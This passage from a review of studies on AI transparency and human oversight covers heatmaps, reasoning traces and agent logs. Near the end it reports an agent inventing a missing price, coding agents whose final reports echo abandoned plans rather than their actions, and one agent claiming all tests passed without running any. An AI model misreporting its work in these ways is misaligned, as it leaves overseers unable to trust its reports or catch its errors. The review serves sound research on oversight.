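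Factory workers caught more of the AI's mistakes with the heatmap, which is unusual. The heatmap showed them where to look, and they also had a picture of a faultless product for comparison. If the coloured area looked the same in both pictures, they had good reason to overrule the AI. A shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge, which may be why radiologists with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer wrong predictions. Their accuracy improved because they accepted more of the correct ones, much like the students in Loft's vehicle experiments.

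The heatmaps helped partly by keeping workers from making the AI's results worse. The AI alone reached 95.6 percent on the factory task, well above workers who saw only its score and just below those who saw heatmaps. The gain may be smaller where people already follow an accurate system.

### A maintenance aid

Rajabiyazdi, whose meta-analysis found no clear average benefit from transparency, also tested explanations herself. Her paper *Automation Transparency in a Machine Learning (ML)-based Decision Support System* describes a simulated aid for deciding when to replace machine parts. The aid used sensor data from a hydraulic system to predict the condition of the system's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. Participants decided whether a part could stay, would need replacing soon, or needed replacing immediately.

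Rajabiyazdi tested 24 chemical engineering students, who each used a graph of feature weights, a set of decision rules, and a display with both. She found no evidence that showing a rationale improved the students' dependence, trust, workload or task performance.

The experiment is weak evidence that explanations don't help. With 24 people each using every display, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. All three displays she describes also gave a rationale. If the experiment had no display without a rationale, it compared forms of explanation and could not show what happens when people get none.

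### Classifying cases and supervising a system

The tasks in Haag's collection include spotting fake hotel reviews, rotten strawberries and toxic comments, and predicting whether borrowers will repay. People judge each case when it appears, whereas on a long flight on autopilot the difficult part is noticing that a decision is needed.

The measures also differ, because Haag pooled only accuracy. His summaries of the individual articles also mention trust, dependence and completion time, but never situation awareness or the response to a first failure. The small average effect he found is therefore good evidence about explanations for routine classification, but it can't show whether an explanation would help someone whose system fails after months of working reliably.

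Average accuracy can also hide a growing tendency to agree with the AI. Haag describes a lending experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations sometimes led people to rely too much on wrong predictions. In Reingold and colleagues' experiment on fake reviews, showing arguments against the AI's prediction reduced this overreliance, but overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies that used explanations and other changes to help people follow AI advice only when it is right. They counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Only two of the 22 studies tested people with relevant expertise, so the studies of factory workers and radiologists are valuable exceptions.

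### Reasoning from language models

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. This text may not match the calculations inside the model, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people judge answers to hard science and mathematics problems. They chose participants with enough schooling to follow the text but not enough to solve most of the problems.

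The study had five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy and hit rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
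| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in Palod and colleagues' study, although the paper concludes that traces persuade people without informing them. The full reasoning raised people's sensitivity (*d′*) from about 0.2 to 0.6, slightly more than the arguments for and against did. But it also made people readier to agree, so they caught no more wrong answers than before. With simpler automation, Loft's group also found higher sensitivity combined with a greater readiness to agree.

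Presenting arguments for and against an answer is the most promising way to catch errors, but the evidence is limited. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 53 and 47 percent could easily be due to chance.

People may also judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberately flawed chains of reasoning. Participants trusted the model mainly when they agreed with its answer, even if they had missed a flaw in the reasoning. Reasoning displays may also become less useful, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026).

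### Checking an agent's steps

An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because it may involve dozens of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its plan and every action, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology firm.

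In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's price and made one up. Only three of the six participants noticed, although the steps were on the screen.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong results 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible. A flowchart can show that the agent's plan was sensible without showing a mistake in how the agent carried it out.

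For the final study, the team added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of steps, with links to the relevant evidence. Participants used this display for half of their tasks and the ordinary record for the other half. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

| | Ordinary record | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
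| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display had no effect on the number of errors people caught, but they were more confident when they missed one. They also seemed to find errors faster, although with 12 people this could be due to chance. The ordinary record already contained every step, so the study compared two transparent displays and can't show how people would do with no record.

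The green ticks beside completed requirements may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so requirements the agent had wrongly recorded as complete also got ticks. This is the faulty-sensor problem again, since the display repeated the error people were supposed to catch.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can inspect everything a coding agent produces. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people did this. Each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and contained a defect that the test didn't catch in the other two. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

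People readily found defects when the test failed, but fixed only 28 of 71 when it passed. They also judged their own checking poorly. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This experiment did not vary transparency, so it can't show whether a better explanation would have helped. It does show that complete access to the agent's work is not enough to ensure that people fix its hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them and advanced programmers 57 percent. Participants who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task, but repairing code takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower checking would catch more defects.

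After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed on fuller tests. They fixed 28 percent of hidden defects before this feedback and 51 percent afterwards. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result fits Wickens's advice to let people experience failures in training.

The effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after they allowed for task difficulty, though 11 tasks are very few. Across both rounds, people fixed about 40 percent of hidden defects whether the failed test came earlier or later in the round, so the failure may not have made them more alert at all.

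Neither this experiment nor the Magentic-UI studies tested situation awareness. The nearest evidence is from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where people watched agents operate websites that used manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so fast. These are self-reports, but they suggest that reading a plan can distract people from the actions it is supposed to explain.

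### An agent's account of its own work

Many people don't watch agents closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a survey in which 40 percent of software practitioners let agents run with little active monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. According to *Waypoint* (2026), the interviewed developers rarely watched the agent work, and some reviewed less code by assuming the agent had followed the plan.

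It is risky to assume that a system's explanation accurately describes what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' plans and final reports with logs of their actions. In 5,115 sessions, the reports mentioned only about 9 percent of the actions on average, which is not a great worry by itself because a report has to be shorter than the log. But in sessions with a recorded plan, agents dropped 28 percent of the planned steps, and the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log.

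A developer who compares the report with the plan may find that the two match, even though the agent did something else. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run. The analysis had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often such reports mislead people. It does suggest the simple safeguard of showing the log beside the report and flagging any claim of success for which the agent never ran a check.
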